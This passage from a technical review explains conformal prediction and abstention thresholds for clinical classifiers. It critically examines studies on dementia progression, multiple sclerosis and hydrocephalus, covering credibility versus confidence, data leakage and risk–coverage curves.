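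Splitting by class also leaves fewer patients for each comparison. If 6 of the 19 earlier patients had progressed, the smallest possible p-value for "will progress" would be 1 in 7, or 0.14. The method could then never rule out progression at an error level of 0.10.

### Ambiguous patients and unfamiliar patients

A model can be in doubt because a patient fits both classes or because the patient fits neither. The two p-values can tell these cases apart:

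| Patient | p-value for "will progress" | p-value for "stable" | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Ambiguous | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

An ambiguous patient would be typical of either class, so confidence is low. A further test that separates the classes might help. An unfamiliar patient would be unusual in both classes, which could indicate a recording error or a disease absent from the earlier data.

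Confidence alone would be misleading here, because the unfamiliar patient has the highest confidence of the three. Confidence measures only how firmly the classifier rules out the class it did not predict. For this patient, "stable" is almost impossible, but the predicted class, "will progress", is nearly as implausible.

Gammerman and Vovk give an example from a program that reads handwritten digits. It mistook a 6 for a 4 with 98.93% confidence but only 1.43% credibility. The low credibility meant that the image was unlike the earlier examples, whichever digit it was taken to be. They suggest trusting a prediction only if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is not low, for instance not below 5%.

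Credibility can reveal an unfamiliar patient only if the nonconformity score can be high for both classes at once. A score based on distance from earlier patients meets this condition, but one minus the model's probability does not, because one of the two classes always has a probability of at least 50%. With that score, credibility is lowest for a patient at exactly 50%, who scores 0.5 for each class. In the example of 20 patients, five earlier patients scored at least 0.5, so both of this patient's p-values would be 6 out of 20, and no patient could have a credibility below 0.30. A patient with a disease absent from the training data might get a probability of 99% and a very high credibility.

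With this score, and without splitting by class, credibility and confidence both rise with the model's highest probability, so all three rank patients in the same order. Conformal prediction then changes where the cut-off falls but not which patients are most doubtful.

### Why neither number is the probability of being right

The woman in the example has a credibility of 0.85 and a confidence of 0.90. Neither value gives the probability that the prediction "will progress" is right.

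The guarantee describes the method over many patients, before anyone looks at a particular one. Shafer and Vovk point out that seeing the result for one patient can completely change the odds that the set is correct. A set with both classes always contains the true class and an empty set never does, whatever the error level. Bellotti and Zhao blur this distinction when they write that a patient whose 95% set contains diseases B and D has one of the two "with 95% probability". Strictly, 95% of all the sets contain the true disease, and the probability for this patient could be higher or lower.

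A prediction with higher credibility is often more likely to be correct, but not always. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a survey first posted in 2019, describes the relationship without this exception. Someone close to the average of both groups might have p-values of 0.95 and 0.90. Their credibility of 0.95 is higher than the woman's 0.85, yet the choice between the classes is almost a coin toss.

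How often a single answer is right also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a class-conditional predictor with an error level of 0.10 gives the single answer "will progress" to 80% of progressors and 10% of stable people. In a group of 100 where half progress, 40 of these answers are right and 5 are wrong, so 89% are right. In a group of 100 where ten progress, 8 are right and 9 are wrong, so fewer than half are right. The error level within each class is the same in both groups.

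*Venn-Abers predictors* (2012) describes a related method for people who want a probability. The method uses isotonic regression, the calibration method that merges neighbouring groups of patients. It fits the regression twice, once with the new patient added as stable and once as a progressor, which gives two probabilities, p₀ and p₁.

For example, if the new patient falls in a merged group of 40 people with 8 progressors, p₀ is 8/41 (19.5%) and p₁ is 9/41 (22.0%). In a group of four with one progressor, they would be 20% and 40%. The wide gap indicates that there is little data. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) combines p₀ and p₁ into one number with the formula p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), which gives 21.4% for the larger group and 33.3% for the smaller one.

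Of the two probabilities, the one that assumes the patient's true outcome is guaranteed to be calibrated. Nobody knows which one that is when the prediction is made, but it hardly matters if the two are close. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) notes that probabilities, unlike p-values, combine easily with the benefits and harms of each decision. Chow's rule can use a Venn-Abers probability directly, but not credibility.

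### A credibility threshold sets aside a fixed share

A classifier can abstain by leaving a patient unclassified when credibility is at or below a threshold t. The guarantee limits how many patients can be left unclassified this way.

Credibility is the largest p-value, so if it is at or below t, the p-value of the true class is too. Under exchangeability, the chance that the true class has a p-value that low is at most t. On average, therefore, a credibility threshold of t leaves at most a share t of patients unclassified.

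A good classifier comes close to this ceiling. If there are no ties, the true class has a p-value at or below t for about a share t of patients. Each of these patients meets one of two fates. If the wrong class also has a p-value at or below t, the patient goes unclassified. If the wrong class has a higher one, the patient gets the wrong class. So:

unclassified share ≈ t − share given the wrong class despite a true-class p-value of t or less

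As a classifier improves, it makes fewer of these errors and the unclassified share rises towards the threshold, t. A perfect classifier with a threshold of 0.75 would leave 75% of patients unclassified, even though it would have classified all of them correctly.

The same reasoning limits the number of correct predictions. A patient gets the right class only if the true class has a p-value above t, and without ties this is true for a fraction of about 1 − t of patients. However much the model improves, at most about 25 of every 100 patients can get a correct prediction with a threshold of 0.75, and at most about 5 with a threshold of 0.95.

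*Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) shows why demanding high credibility is odd. One criterion it describes compares conformal predictors by their average second-largest p-value, where lower is better. If two predictors tie, the one with the lower average credibility is better, because its wrong classes have smaller p-values.

The nonconformity score affects which patients a high threshold discards. One of the irises that Shafer and Vovk studied had a longer sepal than any of the 24 flowers they compared it with. The longer sepals in that sample all belonged to one species, so the flower was easy to classify. All three scores they tried led to the right answer, but the flower's credibility was 32% with the nearest-neighbour score, 8% with the species average and 100% with the support-vector machine. The flower looked strange under the nearest-neighbour score mainly because,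 unlike two-thirds of the plants, it didn't share its exact sepal length with another plant.

The medical equivalent would be a person with much worse memory than any earlier progressor. A score based on distance from the average progressor would make this person look atypical, and a high credibility threshold would withhold a prediction that any doctor could make. Using one minus the model's probability as the score avoids this problem, because extreme cases get the best scores. The threshold discards patients with probabilities closest to 50% first, which is sensible, but it still discards far too many. If a model is right 95% of the time and there are no ties, a threshold of 0.75 leaves at least 70% of patients unclassified.

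Tied scores can loosen the relationship between the threshold and the unclassified share. Some support-vector machines give most earlier patients a score of zero. A new patient who also scores zero for the true class then has a p-value of 1 and passes any threshold. The ceiling of t still applies, but a good classifier may stay far below it, and the share of patients who get the right class can exceed 1 − t.

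In *Ensemble learning with Conformal Predictors*, a study of mild cognitive impairment (MCI), Pereira, Guerreiro and colleagues (2018) state the ceiling on the share of patients a model can classify, but they tried thresholds from 0.75 to 0.95. They combined many models and left a patient unclassified only if every model's credibility was too low. The ceiling applies to each model separately, so the combination can classify more people than a single model can.

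A low threshold makes more sense. If new patients are like the earlier ones, at most about 5% of them should have a credibility of 0.05 or less. These patients are worth checking. If a clinic finds that 15% of its patients score that low, they are probably not like the earlier ones.

### A confidence threshold rewards a better classifier

The alternative is to classify a patient only if confidence is at least c, which means the second-largest p-value is at most 1 − c. At c = 0.95, the unclassified patients are those whose prediction set at an error level of 0.05 contains both classes.

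No formula fixes their number in advance. It depends on how often the model can rule out the wrong class, so a better model leaves fewer patients unclassified. A comparison between a perfect classifier and one that assigns its scores at random makes the difference clear:

| Rule | Unclassified by the random classifier | Unclassified by the perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility above 0.75 | 56% | 75% |
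| Confidence of at least 0.95 | 90% | 0% |

(The random classifier's two p-values are independent here, and there are no ties. Both are at or below 0.75 with probability 0.75², or 56%, and both are above 0.05 with probability 0.95², or 90%.)

Under the credibility rule, the random classifier gives more patients an answer than the perfect one does. The confidence rule corrects this, so that the perfect classifier gives more patients an answer.

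A confidence threshold c also limits wrong answers. When the predicted class is wrong, the p-value of the true class is at most the second-largest p-value, which is at most 1 − c. So at a threshold of 0.95, the model assigns the wrong class to at most 5% of *all* patients. The limit on selective risk is weaker because the same errors are divided by the smaller number of classified patients. If the model classifies 40% of patients, up to 12.5% of its predictions could be wrong.

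A clinic can require both high confidence and a low minimum level of credibility, as Gammerman and Vovk suggest. It then leaves patients unclassified if their cases are ambiguous (low confidence) or unlike the training data (very low credibility).

### Multiple sclerosis at three confidence levels

*Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* (Parakkal Sreenivasan, Vaivade and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when the level changes. Multiple sclerosis usually begins with relapses and recoveries, and may later turn into a form in which disability builds up steadily. Doctors typically recognise this change about three years late, and most drugs for the relapsing form do little good once it has happened.

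The researchers used a Swedish registry to train a model that tells the two forms apart from the records available at each hospital visit. They used a split, class-conditional predictor, with 720 patients for calibration. They then tested it on 28,323 visits by 3,595 other patients:

| Confidence level | Visits with both classes | Visits with one class, wrong | Error rate among single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
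| 93% | 150 (0.5%) | 2,073 | 7.4% |
| 95% | 1,419 (5.0%) | 1,437 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 5,001 (17.7%) | 382 | 1.6% |

The model produced no empty sets. At the 93% level, it was wrong about 7.8% of visits in the relapsing form and 5.8% in the progressive form, both close to the 7% target.

Raising the threshold from 93% to 95% withdrew the single answer for each of 1,269 visits and removed 636 errors. About half of the withdrawn answers had therefore been wrong, the error rate expected from guessing at random between two classes. Raising it from 95% to 99% withdrew another 3,582 answers and removed 1,055 errors, so only about 29% of these had been wrong.

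The additional two-class answers helped with some implausible predictions. The progressive form does not normally turn back into the relapsing form, but the model predicted this for 23 patients. For one of them, it predicted the progressive form at four visits in a row and then the relapsing form at the next. At the 95% level, several of these visits got both classes instead. The researchers say the model then "does not make any errors", which is true in the conformal sense, but only because it no longer chooses between the two forms.

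Some of the errors may also be early detections. Just 118 patients in the relapsing group accounted for 57% of the wrong "progressive" predictions, and for many of them the "progressive" prediction grew steadily stronger. The researchers suggest that some of these patients had already entered the progressive form but their doctors hadn't yet recorded it. Without later diagnoses or an independent review, it is hard to know how many.

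### Choosing the level with the most single-class answers

Parakkal Sreenivasan and colleagues used the 93% level for most of their results because it gave the highest proportion of correct single-class answers. In *Targeted CSF metabolomics and conformal prediction improve diagnostic accuracy*, Hofling, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) chose 91% because it gave the most single-class answers. Choosing the level this way largely undoes the purpose of the method.

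The error level that gives the most patients a single class is roughly the one that reproduces forced prediction. This is easiest to see when the score is one minus the model's probability. A patient at exactly 50% then has two equal p-values, each close to the model's error rate under forced prediction, because the earlier patients with scores above 0.5 are the ones the model got wrong. Patients near 50% get both classes if the chosen error level is below this rate, and an empty set if it is above. If the level matches the rate, almost everyone gets a single class.

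Both studies fit this pattern. At the 93% level, the multiple sclerosis model gave a single class at 99.5% of visits. Hofling and colleagues used an error level of 0.09, and their model's error rate without conformal prediction was 0.08.

Their study was about normal pressure hydrocephalus, in which fluid enlarges the brain's cavities and causes problems with walking, thinking and bladder control. Surgeons can treat it by draining the fluid through a tube, but doctors can mistake it for Alzheimer's disease. The model used age, sex and substances in spinal fluid to tell hydrocephalus from Alzheimer's disease, MCI and frontotemporal dementia. The researchers chose the transductive version because they had fewer than 300 patients in total.

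The model gave 27 of the 35 test patients with hydrocephalus the right class, 2 the wrong class and 6 both classes. The paper reports an accuracy of 94% for this group, which matches 33 out of 35, so it appears to count the two-class answers as correct. The model gave a single, correct class to 77% of the whole group and was right about 27 of the 29 patients (93%) to whom it gave only one class. All three percentages are accurate, but a surgeon deciding whether to operate needs to know which one is being reported.

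The researchers interpret the six two-class answers as a sign that these patients may have had both hydrocephalus and Alzheimer's disease. Four of the six had a brain biopsy, and three of the biopsies showed the changes of Alzheimer's disease. But so did 58 of the 80 biopsies (73%) in the hydrocephalus group, so three out of four is about what would be expected from any four of them. In their study of Parkinson's disease, Bi and colleagues warn against this reading because two labels in a set mean that the method could not rule out either one, and the patient need not have both diseases.

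The costs of an error and of no answer are a better basis for the choice. Suppose every error at a multiple sclerosis visit does 1 unit of harm and every two-class answer does d. The total harm is 2,073 + 150d at the 93% level, 1,437 + 1,419d at 95% and 382 + 5,001d at 99%. Of these three levels:

- 99% is best if d is below about 0.29.
- 95% is best if d is between about 0.29 and 0.50.
- 93% is best if d is above about 0.50.

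The 93% level is therefore the best of the three only when no answer is at least half as bad as an error, which is also the point where Chow's rule stops declining altogether. If a two-class answer only means that a neurologist takes a closer look, d is probably much lower and 99% would be the better choice. (A calculation for real use would give different weights to the two kinds of error.)

The guarantee applies to a confidence level chosen in advance, but Parakkal Sreenivasan and colleagues read the 93% level off a plot of their test results. With 28,323 visits, this probably made little difference to the error rate. But in a test group of about 80 people, like the one in the hydrocephalus study, picking the best-looking level afterwards could make the results look better than they are.

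Gammerman and Vovk advise against relying on a single confidence level. They describe a patient with acute abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. At the 90% level, the prediction set contained only dyspepsia (indigestion), the correct diagnosis. At 95% it also included an inflamed gallbladder, and at 99% it added appendicitis, pancreatitis and non-specific pain. A doctor could treat the indigestion and still decide to check for appendicitis, which is dangerous to miss.

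Software that automatically decides whether to show a prediction still needs a fixed threshold, and clinicians have rarely helped set it. In *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, Vazquez and Facelli (2022) reviewed 14 papers on clinical uses of the method and found that researchers had done most of the work without input from practising clinicians.

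## What the dementia studies found

Studies have consistently found that when a dementia model can decline to classify some people, its remaining predictions contain fewer errors. The share of people left unclassified has varied widely. It was about a quarter for one model and 91% for another.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two groups of people. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) began in 2003 and has recruited participants at more than 50 research sites in the United States and Canada. It has run in several phases (ADNI-1, ADNI-GO, ADNI-2 and ADNI-3) and collects brain scans, blood, spinal fluid and cognitive test scores. The Cognitive Complaints Cohort in Lisbon follows people who have noticed problems with their memory or thinking, and relies on a long set of Portuguese cognitive tests.

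### Leaving out the middle of the probability range

Korolev and colleagues took their 259 people from ADNI-1, and 139 of them progressed to Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The cut-offs of 30% and 70% improved the model's results for the 73% or so of people whom it still classified:

| | Everyone classified | Most confident 73% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.4% | 91.7% |
| Specificity | 76.4% | 83.2% |
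| Average of the two | 79.9% | 87.4% |
| Would progress after "will progress" | 60.2% | 70.1% |
| Would progress after "stable" | 8.5% | 4.1% |

The last two rows are the researchers' estimates for a group in which 30% of people progress, which is more typical of a memory clinic than the 54% in their own sample. In such a group, three in ten people given a confident "will progress" prediction would still be free of dementia after three years. Confident "stable" predictions would be wrong much less often.

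When forced to classify everyone, the model misclassified about 51 of the 259 people. If it declined progressors and stable people in equal proportions, about 24 errors remained among the 189 people it still classified. The other 27 or so errors would then have been among the 70 people it declined, an error rate of about 39%. Chow's rule would predict this, because everyone in the declined group had a probability between 30% and 70%, and a well-calibrated model should misclassify about 30% to 50% of such people.

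The researchers tested the model by cross-validation, training it on nine-tenths of the people, testing it on the other tenth, and repeating this until everyone had been in a test group. They also chose the number of measurements without using the test group. This avoided the problem in the glaucoma study, which counted training cases in its results. But all 259 people came from the same cohort, and the researchers said the model still needed testing on an independent one.

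The model was best at finding people who were already close to dementia. It identified 93.1% of those who progressed within six months but only 71.3% of those who progressed in the third year. People who progress later have the most time to plan or start treatment, so they may benefit most from a prediction.

Pereira, Mendonça and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a reliable prediction of conversion from Mild Cognitive Impairment*, tried to predict the timing directly. Their model first predicted whether a person in ADNI would progress, and then whether this would happen within two years or between two and four. They called the results promising but had too few late progressors to train the second step well.

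### Fifty models and a credibility threshold

The Lisbon researchers found that naive Bayes predicted progression better than several more complex classifiers. But its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1 for Chow's rule to work, so they tried conformal prediction. *Towards Trustworthy Predictions of Conversion from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Dementia* (Pereira, Cardoso and colleagues, 2017) describes their first attempt, which made few errors at high credibility thresholds but left many people unclassified.

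In 2018 Pereira and colleagues combined 50 conformal predictors to improve on this. They used 402 people from the Lisbon cohort, of whom 175 progressed within four years and 227 stayed stable. Each predictor used a naive Bayes model trained on a random resample of the patients and a random three-quarters of the measurements. A predictor voted for a class only if its prediction had a credibility above the threshold, and the patient was assigned to the class with the most votes. If none of the 50 voted, the patient was left unclassified.

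| Credibility threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | F-measure | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary naive Bayes ensemble) | 76.4% | 83.7% | 0.805 | – |
| 0.75 | 87.2% | 82.5% | 0.846 | 23.31 |
| 0.80 | 89.7% | 83.8% | 0.865 | 34.18 |
| 0.85 | 90.5% | 86.9% | 0.886 | 48.89 |
| 0.90 | 89.8% | 88.2% | 0.889 | 61.08 |
| 0.95 | 92.7% | 90.9% | 0.917 | 75.87 |

The F-measure combines sensitivity with precision, the share of "will progress" predictions that are right. Its values in this table are very close to the overall share of correct predictions, so the error rate fell from about 19.5% with no threshold to about 8.3% at the highest threshold.

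For comparison, the researchers applied the same thresholds to the probabilities from ordinary naive Bayes models. The F-measure stayed between 0.803 and 0.806, and the models classified almost every patient, because naive Bayes is so overconfident.

The unit of the last column is unclear, because the paper's methods section describes it as a number of cases and the results section as a percentage. The figures can't be counts out of all 402 people. If they were, the ensemble at the 0.75 threshold would have removed about 20 errors by declining only 23 people. It would have been wrong for about 85% of that group, and could have done well on them just by reversing its answers.

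The figures are most likely percentages. They are unlikely to be counts out of the 80 or so people in each test group, because the paper gives an average of 75.87 with a spread of ±9.23 at the highest threshold, which hardly fits below a maximum of about 80.

On that reading, the lowest threshold left about 94 people unclassified, and the model would have been wrong about roughly 31 of them. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 left another 211 people unclassified but removed only about 40 more errors. Some 170 people lost a correct prediction. If no answer is more than about a fifth as bad as an error, the higher threshold does more harm than good. (These estimates also assume that the ensemble declined progressors and stable people in equal proportions.)

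### Plain logistic regression does about as well

In *Targeting the uncertainty of predictions at patient-level using an ensemble of classifiers*, Pereira, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) tested whether other methods could classify more people. They trained six types of classifier on the same 402 people and compared several measures of uncertainty, including each classifier's own probabilities, probabilities corrected by Platt scaling or isotonic regression, Venn-Abers probabilities and credibility.

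The table gives the share of people classified at each threshold, with the AUC among those people in brackets.

| Classifier and measure of doubt | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, own probability | 96% (0.876) | 90% (0.884) | 86% (0.891) |
| Naive Bayes, isotonic regression | 65% (0.885) | 30% (0.901) | 12% (0.935) |
| Naive Bayes, Venn-Abers | 57% (0.885) | 17% (0.957) | 5% (0.986) |
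| Naive Bayes, credibility | 40% (0.933) | 21% (0.964) | 9% (0.993) |
| Logistic regression, own probability | 61% (0.916) | 41% (0.931) | 27% (0.943) |
| Logistic regression, credibility | 42% (0.939) | 21% (0.959) | 10% (0.968) |

With no threshold, naive Bayes had an AUC of 0.869 and logistic regression 0.866. The AUC rose to 0.993 with a threshold, but only about 36 of the 402 people were included in that calculation. AUC tends to rise whenever people with mid-range scores are left unclassified, so a fair comparison requires methods that classify about the same number of people.

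Naive Bayes with a credibility threshold of 0.80 classified 40% of people, with an AUC of 0.933. Logistic regression with a probability threshold of 0.90 classified 41%, with an AUC of 0.931. Naive Bayes had higher sensitivity (92.8% against 88.1%) and logistic regression had higher specificity (92.2% against 89.7%), so neither was clearly better.

Conformal prediction corrected the overconfidence of naive Bayes. But the probabilities from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, were already good enough to decide which patients to leave unclassified. Pereira and colleagues themselves call logistic regression a competitive option for users who want more predictions.

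Isotonic regression recalibrated most of the classifiers better than Platt scaling did, even though Platt scaling usually suits small samples and the researchers had data on only a few hundred people. After Platt scaling corrected naive Bayes, nobody had a predicted probability above 90% for either class.

The credibility results also conflict with the theory. If no scores are tied, at most about 20%, 10% and 5% of people should get a correct class at these three thresholds. For naive Bayes the figures come to about 36%, 20% and 9%, and the other five classifiers exceed the limits too. The paper doesn't explain the excess, and until someone does, another clinic can't assume that the same thresholds would let it classify as many people.

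### Recovering patients by combining methods

Different methods often leave different people unclassified, so combining them can give more people a prediction. In the 2020 study, the ensemble used the prediction with the highest certainty value among those above the threshold. It left a person unclassified only if no method produced a prediction above the threshold.

The researchers tried several combinations, first on the Lisbon data and then on 265 people from ADNI-2, of whom 122 progressed within four years. At the 0.90 threshold, three of the combinations gave these results, again with AUC in brackets:

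| Methods combined | Lisbon | ADNI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98% (0.757) | 99% (0.757) |
| All except those that had done badly in Lisbon | 53% (0.866) | 67% (0.890) |
| Conformal predictors only | 28% (0.947) | 32% (0.979) |

Combining all the methods in an ensemble gave almost every patient a prediction, but the AUC was lower than that of naive Bayes alone with no threshold. The ensemble chose the prediction with the largest value, even though credibilities and probabilities aren't comparable. For example, if one method predicted "stable" with a credibility of 0.92 and naive Bayes predicted "will progress" with an unreliable probability of 0.99, the ensemble would choose "will progress". Naive Bayes and the neural network often produced values this high even when they were wrong, so they could override better methods.

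Combining only conformal predictors reduces this problem. In Lisbon, it classified 52%, 28% and 14% of people at the three thresholds, compared with 42%, 21% and 10% for logistic regression with credibility. In ADNI-2, it classified 57%, 32% and 21%.

But in Lisbon, plain logistic regression classified more people than the conformal ensemble at every threshold. When the two classified nearly the same number, their error rates were close. The ensemble made about 7 errors among 113 people at the 0.90 threshold, and logistic regression made about 9 among 109 at the 0.95 threshold. With so few errors, chance could easily explain the difference.

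The researchers chose the last two combinations in the table after seeing how each method performed in Lisbon, so the Lisbon results may overstate how well those combinations work. ADNI-2 was a fairer test of the choice. However, the researchers selected new measurements and trained new models for the ADNI data, so it is still unknown whether a model trained in Lisbon would work in North America.

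The conformal ensemble had a low error rate in these two cohorts, but theory doesn't ensure the same elsewhere, although the paper describes the ensemble as having "guaranteed validity". As the paper explains earlier, a conformal predictor loses this guarantee when it has to name a single class, and some members of the ensemble do. Choosing the highest value from several predictors weakens the guarantee further.

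### Prediction sets for later patients

Bondade (2026), in *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, used prediction sets instead of a credibility threshold. The study covers 741 people from all phases of ADNI, of whom 240 progressed within four years. The model uses cognitive scores, brain volumes and changes between visits. It also uses persistent homology, a mathematical method, to describe the shape of each person's path through the repeated measurements. This raised the AUC by only 0.006, which could be chance.

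Bondade trained the model on 330 people from ADNI-1 and tested it on 411 people who joined later phases. The predictor was class-conditional, with an error level of 0.10 for each class. In the later group, 96.9% of the prediction sets contained the true outcome.

Many did so by naming both outcomes:

| Prediction set | Random splits of the data | Later ADNI phases |
|---|---|---|
| "Stable" only | 45.9% | 58.3% |
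| "Will progress" only | 23.9% | 3.6% |
| Both | 30.2% | 38.1% |

All the errors were among the 61.9% of later patients who got a single class, so the error rate in that group was about 5%. That is much lower than the 17.8% error rate from calling everyone stable.

The benefit went mostly to stable people. About 73 of the 411 people progressed, but only about 15 people got "will progress" as their only class. Even if all 15 did progress, the model did not single out the other 58, or about four in five. About 240 people got "stable" alone, and at most 13 of them progressed. A clinic could use these results to decide who needs fewer check-ups, but it would find few candidates for early treatment.

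Bondade says that the 96.9% is an observed result and that the guarantee doesn't cover the later group. In ADNI-1, 50.6% of people progressed, so the two groups are not exchangeable. Only the 90.4% from cross-validation has a formal basis.

The paper describes the model's probabilities for the later group as overconfident because their calibration slope was 2.06, but a slope above 1 usually indicates underconfidence. The slope is the factor by which the log odds must be multiplied to match the outcomes, so 2.06 suggests that the probabilities were not extreme enough. They could still have been too high on average, since progression was almost three times as common in the training group. Either way, the model would need recalibration before clinical use, as the paper says.

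### How an AUC of 0.934 became 0.859

Bondade also checked how much data leakage had inflated the results. Leakage means that a model in testing has access to information it wouldn't have when making a real prediction. The audit looked for five kinds:

- Some visits took place after the person had already developed dementia.
- Follow-up differed in length between progressors and stable people.
- The same person could appear in both the training and the test cohort.
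- The software used test patients' data when it put the measurements on a common scale.
- The conformal predictor's calibration patients were not properly comparable with its test patients.

Without any corrections, the AUC was 0.934. Applying the same four-year limit to everyone reduced it to 0.833, and the other corrections raised it slightly, to 0.859. So almost all of the inflation came from unequal follow-up. If one group's records cover a longer period than the other's, a model can learn to recognise record length instead of signs of disease.

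The corrected model may still have some of this problem. It uses only visits before dementia, but the number of visits is one of its inputs and can reveal part of the outcome. A person who progresses after a year has few such visits, while a stable person may have four years of them. Several other inputs, including the shape measure that the model relied on most, also depend on the number of visits. A doctor seeing a patient for the first time would have none of this information.

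For the same reason, the AUC of 0.859 is not directly comparable with the 0.87 that Korolev and colleagues reported. Their model used measurements from a single visit at the start of the study.

Bondade describes the work as the first split-conformal guarantee for individual patients in any model of progression to Alzheimer's disease. This may be true, since the 2020 Lisbon study used the transductive version. In places, Bondade makes the broader claim that it is the first such guarantee of any kind that makes no assumption about the shape of the data. But the Lisbon group had published conformal predictions of progression in 2017, including some for ADNI, and in 2020 it used prediction sets with the same kind of guarantee in both cohorts. Vazquez and Facelli included the group's work in their 2022 review. Bondade's new contribution is a test on people who joined the study years after the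 training group.

### Other recent uses of uncertainty

Much of the other recent work on conformal prediction in brain disease concerns diagnosis, including the studies of Parkinson's disease and hydrocephalus by Bi and colleagues and Hofling and colleagues. Two 2025 studies are closer to the prediction of dementia.

*AI-Based Classification of Mild Cognitive Impairment and Cognitively Normal Patients* (Christodoulou, Christofi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether a person currently has mild cognitive impairment, which is easier to check than a prognosis. The model uses sex, age, diastolic blood pressure and the levels of two proteins linked to Alzheimer's disease. Three tree-based classifiers vote, and the model gives no answer unless at least two agree with a high enough probability.

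The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of 83.2%, with 23.3% of cases flagged as uncertain, but the detailed results don't show these two figures together. At the threshold that gave 83.2% accuracy, the model declined to classify 258 of 592 test cases, or 43.6%. No threshold in the results table gives 23.3%.

| Probability threshold | Declined | Accuracy among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 8.4% | 75.3% |
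| 0.80 | 25.0% | 78.8% |
| 0.85 | 32.9% | 80.4% |
| 0.90 | 43.6% | 83.2% |
| 0.95 | 58.1% | 84.3% |

At 0.90, the model made 56 errors, while the best single classifier made 161 when it had to classify everyone. Christodoulou and colleagues report that 90.5% of cases were "correct or uncertain", but this figure is of little use because a model that declined every case would score 100%.

The test may also have been too easy. The data consist of visit records, and one person can have several. The paper doesn't mention keeping all of a person's records in either the training set or the test set, so the model may have been trained on one visit and tested on a later visit by the same person. If so, part of its accuracy could come from recognising people from the training set.

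In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025) predicted how the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, would change over time, and used conformal prediction to put a band around each forecast. They then classified every person with MCI, however uncertain the forecast, by the fastest rate of shrinkage within the band instead of the most likely one. A person with an uncertain forecast is therefore more likely to count as high-risk.

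The cohort included 258 progressors and 462 stable people. Using the worst case raised sensitivity from 74.0% to 91.5% but lowered precision from 43.2% to 39.5%. In a group of this size, that means about 45 more progressors found and about 111 more false alarms. The rule would label about 598 of the 720 people high-risk, and its precision is only a little better than the 35.8% that would come from labelling everyone high-risk.

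This approach could make sense if missing a patient who will develop dementia is far worse than a false alarm and the next step is cheap and harmless. It would be a poor way to choose patients for a drug that can cause bleeding in the brain.

### What research cohorts leave untested

The evidence is less varied than it may seem from the number of papers, because several studies drew participants from the same sources. The 2018 and 2020 Lisbon studies used the same 402 people. Bondade's training group came from ADNI-1, as did the people Korolev and colleagues studied. The later test group included people from ADNI-2, the phase that supplied the second cohort in the 2020 study. If ADNI participants are unusual in some way, most of these results share the problem.

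They do differ from the general population. ADNI participants are mostly white, and those with MCI had about 16 years of education on average. The Lisbon patients had 9 or 10. Progression was also common in most of the samples:

| Study | People | Follow-up | Progressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korolev and colleagues | 259 (ADNI-1) | 3 years | 54% |
| Pereira and colleagues, 2018 | 402 (Lisbon) | 4 years | 44% |
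| Pereira and colleagues, 2020 | 265 (ADNI-2) | 4 years | 46% |
| Bondade | 741 (ADNI, all phases) | Up to 4 years | 32% |

Most of these rates are well above the 29.6% in the INTERCEPTOR project's memory clinics, so more of the "will progress" predictions would be wrong in those clinics.

These percentages also depend on how researchers define "stable". The Lisbon researchers counted people as stable only if they still had MCI after four years or more. They therefore included people who progressed in the second year but excluded those who left that year without dementia, which makes progression look more common than it was. Bondade's rules have the opposite effect because they require only half a year of observation, and some people counted as stable may have developed dementia after they left. A clinic can't select patients by length of follow-up, because it has to make a prediction before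 it knows who will stay in touch.

The outcome is also uncertain. In most of these studies, a progressor is someone whom a doctor diagnosed with Alzheimer's dementia. Korolev and colleagues note that such diagnoses agree with examination of the brain in only 70% to 90% of cases. Some predictions may therefore have been counted as wrong because the diagnosis was wrong, or as correct because they matched a mistaken diagnosis.

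Treatment has changed since researchers collected most of the data. ADNI-1 enrolled its participants almost two decades before the antibody drugs for early Alzheimer's disease reached clinics. If these drugs delay dementia, a model trained on untreated people will overestimate how many treated people progress within four years. None of the studies tested whether its predictions could identify who benefits from treatment.

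None of the studies gave the model's results to doctors to see whether their decisions improved, or compared the health of patients whose doctors had the model with that of patients whose doctors didn't. Korolev and colleagues suggest further tests, such as amyloid scans, for people the model can't classify, and Pereira and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2018. Neither group tested whether the extra examinations would distinguish the unclassified people who would develop dementia from those who would remain stable.

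## How to tell whether declining helps

The dementia studies reported error rates at only a few thresholds, which makes it hard to compare models that classified different shares of people. Researchers who study abstention make such comparisons with a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of people classified (the coverage).

### The risk–coverage curve

To draw the curve, researchers use the model to classify every patient in a test group whose outcomes they already know. They sort the patients by how uncertain their classifications are, remove the patient with the most uncertain one, and recalculate the error rate among the rest. They repeat this until only one patient is left.

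Suppose a model classifies ten patients, ranked in order of doubt, and gets the fourth, eighth and tenth wrong. The table, read from the bottom up, shows what happens as the model declines to classify more patients.

| Coverage | Most doubtful patient still classified | Error rate | Error rate with an ideal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Right | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | Right | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | Right | 0% | 0% |
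| 40% | Wrong | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | Right | 17% | 0% |
| 70% | Right | 14% | 0% |
| 80% | Wrong | 25% | 13% |
| 90% | Right | 22% | 22% |
| 100% | Wrong | 30% | 30% |

A stricter threshold is not always better. Declining three of ten patients cuts the error rate from 30% to 14%, but declining three more raises it to 25%, because the model loses three correct predictions and still makes one error.

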